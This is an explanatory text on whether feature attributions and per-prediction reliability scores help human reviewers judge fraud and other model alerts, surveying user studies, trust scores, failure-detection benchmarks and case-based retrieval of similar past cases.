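The check also depends on there being one list of reasons to judge, but different explanation methods can produce different lists. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared lists of six features from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree-based models, for payments at the online merchant described earlier. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their features in common, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%, or between one and two features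 out of six. LIME's lists were also repetitive. They used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of the lists.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, and a bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first but against it in the second. This person concluded that the first explanation made the prediction trustworthy and the second did not.

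How much explanation methods disagree depends on the data. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found little agreement on news texts, where the rankings of the most important words usually matched in fewer than one position in ten. On images divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches almost identically. They also asked 25 people, 20 of whom had used explanation methods in their work, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

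Two explanations of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a model's score rises with the payment amount up to $1,000 and then stays level. For a $5,000 payment, small changes in the amount don't affect the score, so LIME gives the amount almost no weight if it samples only close to that payment. SHAP compares the payment with typical ones of perhaps $50 and attributes a large share of the score to the amount. A reviewer who sees a bar for the amount would need to know which comparison it shows to interpret it.

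Even routine data preparation can change an attribution. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) rounded people's ages into a few bands before giving them to a model that predicts income. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested, but every version of the banding changed SHAP's attribution for age by more than it varied between repeated runs on the original data. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP between runs. The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. This suggests that reviewers can rely more on which features rank highest than on the exact size of each attribution.

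### Students reviewing alerts with and without SHAP

To find out whether an attribution helps, researchers must compare reviewers who see both the score and the attribution with reviewers who see only the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment with five anaesthesiologists lacked this comparison. The anaesthesiologists did better with a model and SHAP than without any aid, but the improvement could have come entirely from the model's predictions.

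Weerts and colleagues compared people's judgments with and without SHAP explanations in two experiments with 159 participants in total. The first involved 102 undergraduates on a machine-learning course. A model had predicted that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the students judged whether each prediction was right. They saw five facts about the person, the model's score and its average score. They judged ten cases first without the SHAP explanations and then again with them.

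The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% of the time with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further test gave stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference, showing that the two results were equivalent to within five percentage points. In a separate set of cases, the students reported nearly the same mental effort, 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it on a nine-point scale.

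Student groups reported in writing that they relied mainly on the facts of the case and then on the model's score. They usually took an intuitive SHAP explanation as a sign that the prediction was right. If an explanation seemed odd, they adjusted the score in their heads. One group reasoned that a score was too low because a capital gain had pulled it down, which made no sense to them. The students were using the plausibility check as intended, but it did not make them noticeably more accurate.

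A student who had already answered without SHAP may have been reluctant to change the answer. The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each case to some participants with SHAP and to others without it. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics grades from 13 features. To measure how well SHAP agreed with human intuition, the researchers had first asked another 20 students how each feature should affect the prediction.

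SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy, and its effect did not depend significantly on how intuitive the explanation was. These results are much less precise than the first experiment's. The estimated range for SHAP's effect runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

Large SHAP contributions drew participants' attention to overlooked facts but did not measurably improve their decisions. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 participants who worked without SHAP mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw that SHAP gave absences a large contribution. However, the participants were students working on small problems, and a professional with dozens of features to check might benefit more from a shortlist.

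### Fraud analysts and a sample that was half fraud

Jesus and colleagues tested three professional fraud analysts on past transactions from the merchant's review band, where the model is least certain. They selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the case data, then also the model score, and finally the score with an explanation from one of three methods. They had to approve or decline every transaction.

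| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

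The analysts were fastest when they had some form of help from the model, but their accuracy was highest, at 62%, when they had none. With the score alone, accuracy fell to 51%, which is about chance. The drop had a p-value of 0.08, which met the study's lenient threshold of 0.10 but not the usual 0.05.

Explanations seemed to recover most of the accuracy that analysts lost when they were given the model's score, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. Even with explanations, the analysts were slightly less accurate than with the case data alone. They also missed at least two thirds of the frauds in every condition that involved the model.

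### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the same merchant and the same three analysts, but made it more like the analysts' ordinary work. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague. They used 500 transactions for each condition, and analysts reviewed only transactions they had not seen before.

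They also measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through mistakes. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the payment. A wrongly declined sale cost 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases were worth three times as much. By Elkan's rule, these costs justify declining a payment when the chance of fraud is above about 21%, leaving aside the option of a senior review.

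Two placebo conditions tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. In one, the screen listed randomly chosen features as though they explained the score. In the other, it listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Passed to a senior | Average time |
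|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

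The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer referrals, because Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every transaction that went to a senior colleague.

None of the three explanation methods significantly improved the analysts' decisions over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Results with real explanations were very similar to those with random features or irrelevant facts.

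The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP (not a significant increase), 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the placebos, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information much lower. So they could recognize senseless explanations, but this did not help them distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

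These ratings distinguish between explanations better than some others in the literature. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a paper on explanations written by language models, cites research in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

### Why the two fraud studies differ

Neither study found a significant gain in accuracy from adding an explanation to the score, so their results agree on the main question. Amarasinghe and colleagues present their results as a sharp contrast with the earlier study and describe its gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported that it was not. The results differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy from 62% to 51% in the earlier study and raised it from 77% to 82% in the later one.

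The share of fraud in the sample explains part of the contrast. Accuracy gives every transaction equal weight, so it depends heavily on catching fraud when half the sample is fraud, but mostly on approving honest payments when only 15% is. If we apply the first study's error rates to a queue with 15% fraud, accuracy is about 77% with the case data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy is now higher with explanations than with the case data alone, even though the analysts' error rates are the same.

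Accuracy is misleading at the real fraud rate, as it is in the example queue. Someone who approved every transaction would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition of the second study. But if all payments were equally large, that person would lose about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

The score still reduces accuracy in the first study after adjusting for the different fraud rates, so those rates don't explain the drop. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected far fewer frauds may have performed worse on an artificially balanced sample. Chance may also have contributed, since the 51% figure comes from only 200 transactions and has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

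### What three analysts can show

Both studies assigned transactions to conditions at random, so differences between conditions are unlikely to come from some cases being easier than others. Only three analysts were available for this work at the partner organisation, too few to assign different analysts to different conditions. Because the studies included all three, the results are informative about that team, but they don't show whether novices or teams handling other kinds of fraud would benefit from explanations.

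The order of the conditions is another weakness. Every analyst began with the case data, then received the score and then the explanations, so practice could account for some of the changes. In the second study, SHAP was the first explanation shown and the placebos were the last. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may have looked slow partly because the analysts had not yet learned to ignore explanations. Practice is less likely to explain the rise in confidence, because confidence fell again when analysts were given the placebos.

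The second study also had only about 75 frauds in each condition, so the drop in frauds caught, from 49% with the score to 39% with LIME, amounts to about eight transactions. This could be chance, or it could be real harm that the study was too small to confirm. The evidence against a large improvement is stronger than the evidence that explanations have no effect.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is larger and includes professionals. It comes from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, whose researchers also took part in both earlier fraud studies. Its 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews with either one of the eight versions of SHAP or no explanation. The screen showed the score, the four features with the largest contributions, short written reasons and the case data.

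No version of the explanation reliably improved accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower to 19% higher than without an explanation, and all of these differences could have been due to chance. Three versions clearly raised participants' confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Participants found some versions much clearer than others, but the clearer versions did not lead to better decisions.

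The error in the model's score affected participants' accuracy far more than the choice of explanation did. The further the score was from the truth, the less likely participants were to decide correctly. This is discouraging for the plausibility check, which would be most useful when the score is wrong.

However, only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and the cases also covered pregnancy risks, income and credit. On four of the five datasets, fewer than one participant in seven said they knew the subject well. The study is therefore stronger evidence about people using SHAP in general than about experts reviewing familiar cases.

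Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, asked security analysts at Tallinn University of Technology to name the five most important features of the university's security alerts and checked whether four explanation methods picked them out. The strong match suggests that the model relied on sensible information, but it could still be wrong about a particular alert. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) found that the industrial experts in its evaluation consistently skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the final recommendation.

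Some evidence also supports using attributions to judge a whole model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) surveyed people who saw SHAP and LIME charts for biased models, and found that better understanding was associated with lower trust. Lower trust is the appropriate response to a biased model, as it was with the wolf classifier. In the tests of single alerts, however, attributions have repeatedly made people more confident but not more accurate.

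### What the analysts wanted to see

After the second fraud study, Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts about how they had used the explanations. One said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth examining. Another stopped using them if they did not make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and checked them against the rest of the screen, which may partly explain why explanations slowed the group down.

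In the plausibility check, a reviewer who sees a senseless reason doubts the alert, whereas the second analyst ignored the explanation. Either response can be sensible, because an odd list may come from a flaw in the model or from an explanation method that approximates the model poorly, and the analyst could not tell which from the screen.

The analysts suggested that the explanations would be more useful if they could easily check the highlighted features against the transaction data, compare them with their own and their team's past decisions, and see how accurate the explanations had been for earlier transactions. An attribution can't provide this history by itself, although some systems use SHAP values to find similar past cases. For example, if a new device and a foreign address top the list for an alert, the merchant's records could show how many earlier alerts with the same top two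 features turned out to be fraud.

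## Scores that rate how reliable a single prediction is

A reliability score condenses the kind of track record the merchant's analysts wanted into one number for the prediction under review. Most of these scores depend on how the case compares with past cases, and some depend on how easily the prediction would change. They work with a finished model, so a bank could add one to its fraud detector without retraining it.

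### The trust score

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues compares a model's prediction with the nearest training cases of each class. It needs the training cases with their known outcomes, a measure of distance between cases, and the class that the model predicted. It ignores the model's own score and inner workings, so it can be used with any classifier. The calculation has two stages:

1. Within each class, find the distance from every case to its k-th nearest neighbour of the same class, and discard the fraction α of cases for which this distance is largest. These isolated cases may be outliers or labelling mistakes.
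2. For the new case, find the nearest remaining case of the predicted class and the nearest remaining case of any other class, and divide the distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

Suppose a payment is at distance 2 from the nearest past fraud and distance 3 from the nearest past honest payment. If the model predicts fraud, the trust score is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If it predicts an honest payment, the score is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. A score above 1 means the nearest past case belongs to the class the model predicted.

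The score depends on only one case from each class, so a single honest payment mislabelled as fraud can change it. The filter reduces this risk but may also discard useful cases, because a new type of fraud starts with only a few scattered examples. Since the score is a ratio, distances of 200 and 300 also give 1.5, even though no past case is then near the payment.

### What the theory proves

Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough training data, a high trust score means that the model agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier and a low one means that it disagrees. The main assumptions are these:

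- Apart from some noise, the cases in each class lie on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the data have features. The filter must discard a larger share of cases than the share that is noise.
- The density of cases changes in a regular way at the edge of each class's dense region.
- A case that is clearly closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another is more likely to belong to the closer class. "Clearly closer" means that the ratio of the two distances is below 1 − γ, for some margin γ.

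If γ is 0.2 and the training data are unlimited, a score below 0.8 means disagreement, a score above 1.25 means agreement, and a score in between is inconclusive. With limited data, the inconclusive range is wider by an amount that depends on the surface's number of dimensions, not on the number of features.

The last assumption is important, and fraud data can violate it. Suppose that honest payments outnumber frauds 99 to 1, and that one kind of payment makes up 10% of frauds but only 1% of honest payments. Only about 9% of payments of this kind are then fraudulent. But if the filter discards the honest ones as isolated, fraud alerts for such payments would get high trust scores. The filter looks at each class separately, so it doesn't account for how rare fraud is.

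### Neighbours inside a neural network

Two payments can look different in the raw data and still be similar in the ways that matter for fraud. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel introduced in 2018, therefore compares cases using the values that a neural network computes internally. A network processes each case in layers, and each layer computes new values from those of the previous layer. At each layer, the method finds the k training cases whose values are most similar to those of the case being predicted. It then counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, do not belong to the predicted class.

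The method compares the count with counts for held-out cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose it uses ten neighbours at each of a network's three layers, and 6 of an alert's 30 neighbours are honest payments. If 15% of held-out cases had six or more neighbours from outside their true class, the alert's "credibility" is 0.15. According to Jiang and colleagues, Papernot and McDaniel found that using neighbours in this way gave better-calibrated estimates of uncertainty and made networks harder to fool with manipulated inputs.

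The method has to store the internal values of every training case, and it requires access to the network's layers, which a vendor may not allow. It can't be used in this form with the merchant's random forest, which has no such layers. The neighbours also depend on what the network has learned. If it has learned to treat most foreign purchases as fraud, an honest holiday purchase may be placed among frauds in the later layers, and its neighbours will make the wrong prediction look reliable.

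### The model's record on similar cases

Local accuracy is the share of the most similar past cases that the model classified correctly. Cases that the model did not train on are best, because a complex model can memorise its training cases and then appear more accurate than it is.

For a fraud alert, local accuracy can be misleading in the same way as overall accuracy. Suppose the model flagged 10 of the 50 most similar past payments, and 3 of those were fraud. Of the 40 it did not flag, 39 were honest. Local accuracy is 42 out of 50, or 84%, but local precision is only 3 out of 10, or 30%. A reviewer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the local precision.

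Both figures also depend on the "most similar" cases being similar enough to be relevant. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) describes two criteria that cover this problem and traces them to work by Leonard and colleagues in 1992. The density criterion requires the training data to contain cases similar to the new one, and the local fit criterion requires the model to make only small errors on those cases. Suchi Saria and Adarsh Subbaswamy proposed using the two together to test individual predictions.

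An alert can pass on density and fail on local fit, or the reverse. If its closest neighbours are far away but the model happened to classify them correctly, it passes only on local fit, which means little without density. An alert with hundreds of close neighbours passes on density, but it fails on local fit if the model got a third of them wrong. Someone still has to decide how close the neighbours must be and how many errors are too many.

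### Distrust measures based on the data

Shahbazi and Asudeh turn sparse data and mixed outcomes into two probabilities. One, P₁, is the probability that a case is an outlier, and the other, P₂, is the probability that it lies in a region where outcomes are uncertain. They combine the two into two measures:

strong distrust = P₁ × P₂

weak distrust = P₁ + P₂ − P₁ × P₂

Strong distrust is high only if both problems are present, while weak distrust is high if either is.

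P₁ is based on the distance from the case to its k-th nearest neighbour, compared with the same distance for every case in the data. In the paper's example, the distance is larger than for 90% of the data. An expert estimates that about 20% of the data are outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so the cut-off for outliers is at about the 80th percentile. The case is one standard deviation beyond it, which gives P₁ = 0.84. P₂ is based on how mixed the neighbours' outcomes are. If P₂ were 0.30, strong distrust would be 0.25 and weak distrust 0.89.

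The expert's estimate strongly affects the result. If the expert had put the share of outliers at 5%, P₁ for the same case would be 0.31. The formulas also treat the two problems as independent, but neighbours in a sparse region are spread over a wide area, so their outcomes may be mixed.

These measures describe the data and do not use the model's prediction, which is a serious limitation for a reviewer. If a fraud alert has many close neighbours, all honest payments, both probabilities and the distrust value are low even though the evidence contradicts the alert. The trust score would be low in this case. Shahbazi and Asudeh found that models made more errors on cases with higher distrust values, but they recommend using the measures alongside other methods.

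### How much a prediction depends on the training data

Schulam and Saria's own method, resampling uncertainty estimation, estimates how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained on different data. The traditional way to find out is the bootstrap: draw a new training set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, train a new model on it, and do this many times. Training a large model hundreds of times is expensive, so Schulam and Saria approximate the result:

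1. From the n training cases, draw n at random with repeats, so that some cases count several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate how the model's parameters would have changed if training had used those counts.
3. Make the prediction again with the changed parameters.
4. Repeat many times and measure how widely the predictions vary.

The second step uses the formula

new parameters ≈ old parameters − H⁻¹L(w − 1)

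where w lists how often each case was drawn, L contains the slope of each case's error with respect to the parameters, and H describes how the total error curves around the old parameters. Schulam and Saria show that the resulting uncertainty is approximately a sum over the training cases, in which each squared error is weighted by how similar the model treats that case to the new one. The score therefore checks local fit, and to some extent density, without anyone having to choose a distance.

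Suppose two alerts have a model score of 0.7. If the resampled scores range from 0.68 to 0.72 for the first alert and from 0.3 to 0.95 for the second, the second alert's score depends much more on which cases happened to be in the training data. The first alert can still be a false alarm, even though its score is stable.

Schulam and Saria tested the method on eight data sets in which a small neural network predicted a quantity, such as the strength of concrete. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a worse reliability score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For most data sets and most definitions of a wrong prediction, their method beat three other methods that also work on already trained models. But on data from a power plant, every method's AUROC was below 0.56.

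The method needs a model whose error changes smoothly with its parameters, which rules out a random forest. The matrix H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for Ant International's model, with 7 billion parameters, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Schulam and Saria mention approximations that avoid storing the whole matrix but did not test them.

### Early comparisons with the model's own score

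A reliability score is only worth adding if it identifies wrong predictions better than the model's own score. Jiang and colleagues compared one such score, the trust score, with the model's own score on five small data sets with three kinds of classifier. They ranked the test cases by each score and checked how often the model was right about the top-ranked cases and wrong about the bottom-ranked ones. The trust score did better throughout, but its advantage shrank as one of the networks trained for longer and became more accurate.

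The trust score's advantage mostly disappeared on images. It gave little or no improvement on three standard image collections, and Jiang and colleagues describe the result on a fourth, with 100 classes, as essentially negative. Using different layers of the network to measure distance made little difference.

A common explanation is that distances become less informative when cases have many features. Suppose each feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. With two features, a square that contains 1% of the cases covers a tenth of each feature's range. With 100 features, a box that contains 1% of the cases covers more than 95% of each range, so the "nearest" 1% may have little in common with the new case. The problem is less severe when features are related to each other, as real ones usually are, and giving irrelevant features little weight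 in the distance can also help. But the merchant's model has 111 features, so the problem is relevant to fraud alerts as well as images.

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared eight alternatives with the softmax score, which is the probability that a neural network gives to the class it predicts. They used six sets of medical images, including kidney cells, chest X-rays and retinas. None of the alternatives was consistently better than the softmax score at identifying errors. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, classified images more accurately but were not consistently better at identifying their own errors.

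The trust score did well on some of the medical data sets but did significantly worse than the softmax score on the kidney cell and pneumonia data sets. On those two, the network's internal values did not separate the classes well, so the nearest cases often belonged to the wrong class.

The softmax score did well even though neural networks are often overconfident. Bernhardt and colleagues explain this with a simulation of two models that make identical predictions. One outputs the true probability p that each prediction is right, and the other outputs 0.9 + 0.1p, so its confidence is never below 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 because they rank the predictions in the same order. Better calibration therefore does not necessarily help a reviewer decide which predictions to check first.

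### Benchmarks from 2026

The softmax score is still hard to beat. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 20 scores on five image-recognition networks. The test images differed from the training images in 77 ways. Some were blurred or noisy, some were drawings, and some were photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks.

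| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Across all five networks, the trust score had a lower AUROC than the softmax score in 368 of the 385 combinations of network and image type, by at most 0.13.

Shin and Kim's explanation is that a network learns to separate the classes, and its softmax score already reflects how well separated a case is. Distances to the different classes therefore mostly measure the same thing. For example, comparing a case only with others in its predicted class, instead of with all cases, improved the AUROC of distance-based scores by 5.6 percentage points. The improvement was only about 0.2 points when Shin and Kim combined those scores with the softmax score.

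Shin and Kim designed their own score, CANARY, to avoid this overlap. It removes the main patterns of variation from the network's internal values, measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class, and combines the result with the softmax score. Its AUROC equalled or exceeded the softmax score's in 379 of the 385 combinations, though the average gains in the table are less than one percentage point. Gains were largest for networks with the weakest softmax scores. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error if the case looks entirely typical of the wrong class, as an honest payment that closely resembles fraud would.

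Adding a distance to a reliability score can make the score worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small images into ten classes and measured how far each image was from the centre of its predicted class. The AUROC was 0.92 for the softmax score and 0.82 for the distance. A formula that combined softmax with the entropy of the class probabilities also reached 0.92, but one that included the distance as well reached only 0.88.

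Gogulapati also used the scores to choose which predictions to accept automatically, with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of the accepted ones would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, the system could accept 84.8% of test images using entropy alone and 80.6% using the three-part formula. With only 250 labelled images, the formula could not meet the guarantee. The experiment was small, with one network trained once, and its distance measure is simpler than the trust score.

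Another approach is to change the input slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or slight blur. On ordinary images, stability identified errors less well than the softmax score for every family of models, and for one family measuring it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. In models trained on retinal scans, many wrong predictions were stable.

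Stability was more useful when something had corrupted the model's confidence. It separated images that an attacker had altered to fool the network from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the softmax score. This could matter for fraud, where criminals also adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. But Kalita and Singh found that an attacker who knows about the stability check can evade it, though fewer of the attacks then succeed. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues on medical images from changed conditions, in which no score was best throughout.

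All of these tests used images, so they don't show whether the trust score still has an advantage on small tables of data, or whether it would have one on fraud alerts.

### Large models

Results for larger models are also mixed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and compares the softmax score with scores meant to show whether the model used the picture. Across 18 pairings of model and test, the softmax score was best on 10, mostly where the model was well calibrated. The new scores were best on the other 8, but in 7 of those they were combined with other signals. In the remaining one, a new score was best on its own, with an AUROC of only 0.58.

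A detector trained to recognise errors can do better. *FailSAE* (2026) trains one for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method first breaks the model's internal values into many simpler features, only a few of which are active for any image. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 on a test with 10 classes and 0.81 on one with 1,000, and it outperformed the other methods the paper compared. Training such a detector requires examples of the model's errors, which a fraud team has only after it completes its investigations.

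A language model answers in text, so there is no fixed list of classes to measure distances to. One option is to use the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Another is semantic entropy, which is calculated by generating several answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. A third is to ask the model how confident it is. In one set of results, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.68 for the answer's probability, 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for the model's stated confidence. In another, semantic entropy scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

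The vision-language results come from openly available models such as LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so they may not apply to the strongest current models. They still suggest that a score shown to work for one model or task should be retested before anyone relies on it for another.

### Why a good benchmark result may not help with alerts

Benchmarks usually measure how well a score identifies errors among all of a model's predictions, but a fraud reviewer sees only the alerts. In the example queue, 120 of the model's 140 errors were false alarms. A reliability score that gave every alert the same low value and every other transaction the same high value would therefore have an AUROC of 0.92 across all the transactions, better than most of the results above. But among the 200 alerts its AUROC would be 0.5, because they would all have the same value.

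A team that wants to help its reviewers should therefore test a reliability score on past alerts alone and check whether it adds anything to the model score. For instance, the team can compare the share of fraud among alerts with similar model scores but different reliability scores. If the share is the same whether the reliability score is high or low, the reliability score is not helping.

### What a single number hides

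Even a reliability score that passes these tests does not show the reviewer the evidence behind it. A trust score of 1.5 could come from two close matches or two very distant ones, and a weak distrust value of 0.89 could reflect sparse data or mixed outcomes. If there are no similar cases, the analyst might phone the customer, whereas if outcomes were mixed, the analyst might look for a detail that distinguishes the frauds from the honest payments. Shahbazi and Asudeh deal with this by showing the two probabilities along with the combined value.

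The two probabilities don't show the past cases behind them, which a reviewer may need in order to combine the score with their own knowledge. Suppose that 7 of the 10 past alerts most similar to the current one were false alarms, and that all 7 came from a hotel chain whose late charges often look suspicious. An analyst has good reason to discount those false alarms if the current payment is to an electronics shop. But if it is to the same hotel chain, the low local precision already reflects the chain's late charges, and an analyst who lowers their estimate again because of them counts the same evidence twice.

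A single number is quick to read, and software can use it to sort a queue. An average might also mislead a reviewer less than a few memorable cases would. But an analyst who sees only "30%" cannot know about the hotels. Researchers have tested how people use such a number with predictions about skin lesions.

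## Finding and showing the past cases most like an alert

The system that Weerts and colleagues built for the Dutch bank Rabobank shows an analyst the past cases behind a figure such as "30%". When the analyst selects an alert, the system finds the k most similar past cases and draws them as points around the alert, coloured by their true outcomes. The analyst sets k with a slider. If many of the nearest points are false positives, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert. Which points appear depends on which cases the system stores and how it measures similarity.

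### The case base

The case base contains cases whose outcomes the bank already knew when it trained the model. The system can keep them all if there are few. If there are many, Weerts and colleagues suggest keeping a sample or a set of typical cases, but they note that sampling may mislead users when one class is rare. For example, if 10 frauds and 90 honest payments closely resemble an alert, the fraud rate among them is 10%. If the bank saves space by keeping every fraud but only one in ten honest payments, the map will show 10 frauds and 9 honest payments, and the fraud rate will appear to be 53%.

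Many suspected money laundering cases are never verified, and Weerts and colleagues recommend giving these their own colour. The same advice could apply to card payments that count as honest only because no customer has complained. Fraud schemes also change over time, so the map could colour cases by age or let the analyst filter out old ones.

### Four ways to measure similarity

The system describes each case by a list of numbers, one per feature, and calculates the distance between cases a and b as

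d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)² )

where the sum runs over the features and wⱼ is the weight of feature j. Weerts and colleagues compare four versions:

| Distance | Numbers compared | Weight of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | The facts of the two cases | 1 |
| SHAP values | The features' contributions to the two scores | 1 |
| Globally weighted | The facts of the two cases | The feature's average SHAP value over all cases, ignoring signs |
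| Locally weighted | The facts of the two cases | The feature's SHAP value for this alert, ignoring its sign |

Comparing cases only by their feature values ignores how the model uses those values. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a payment is over $10,000. Two payments may be identical except that one is just below this limit and the other just above it. Their feature values are almost the same, but they go down different branches and may get very different scores.

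SHAP distance has the opposite weakness, because payments with similar explanations can have very different facts. Suppose an alert is for $10,100, and two past payments match it in everything but the amount. The amount adds 0.40 to the score of any payment over $10,000 and takes 0.05 off the score of any smaller one. If $100,000 counts as 1 on the scale for amounts, the distances from the alert are:

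| Past payment | By feature values | By SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| $9,900 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| $60,000 | 0.499 | 0 |

By SHAP values, the $60,000 payment is a perfect match, though few analysts would consider it similar.

A reviewer may need to see past cases that the model treated differently from the alert, although Weerts and colleagues find it unintuitive to judge a prediction by such cases. Suppose a model's fraud score jumps at $10,000. If payments just below and just above that amount turn out to be fraud equally often, the jump is probably a flaw in the model, and an analyst can discover this only by seeing payments from both sides of the threshold.

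Weighting the feature values is a compromise in which the system still compares facts but gives more weight to those that matter more to the model. With local weights, a feature that is important on average but contributed nothing to this alert's score is ignored. Neither kind of weighting solves the $10,000 problem, however, because a weight between 0 and 1 cannot increase a difference of 0.002.

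SHAP values are also easier to compare, because they are all in the units of the score. With raw facts, someone has to decide how far apart two types of merchant are, or how many dollars of difference count as much as an hour.

### A forerunner from 2005

The locally weighted distance closely follows the method in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005). That method fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour near a case, much as LIME did eleven years later. It then weights each feature by the size of its coefficient when it searches the training data for the most similar case.

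In one example, a neural network predicted a blood-alcohol level of 26 for a man who weighed 79 kg and had drunk 9.9 units in 200 minutes. The system retrieved the case of a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units in 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It added a short explanation that the longer time and smaller amount had both lowered the second man's level. For someone who had drunk nothing, the amount was the only important feature, because the level is zero whatever the person's weight or sex. Global weights, which are the same for every case, would not have shown this.

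Nugent and Cunningham wanted to present "cases that reinforce the black box's prediction", whereas Weerts and colleagues wanted to give analysts evidence that could count for or against an alert. A system that retrieves only supporting cases can make a prediction easier to understand, but it will also do this for false alarms.

### Distances inside a neural network

If the model is a neural network, the system can also compare cases by what the network has learned. The last hidden layer turns each case into a list of numbers just before the output, and the distance is

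d(a, b) = √( Σⱼ (hⱼ(a) − hⱼ(b))² )

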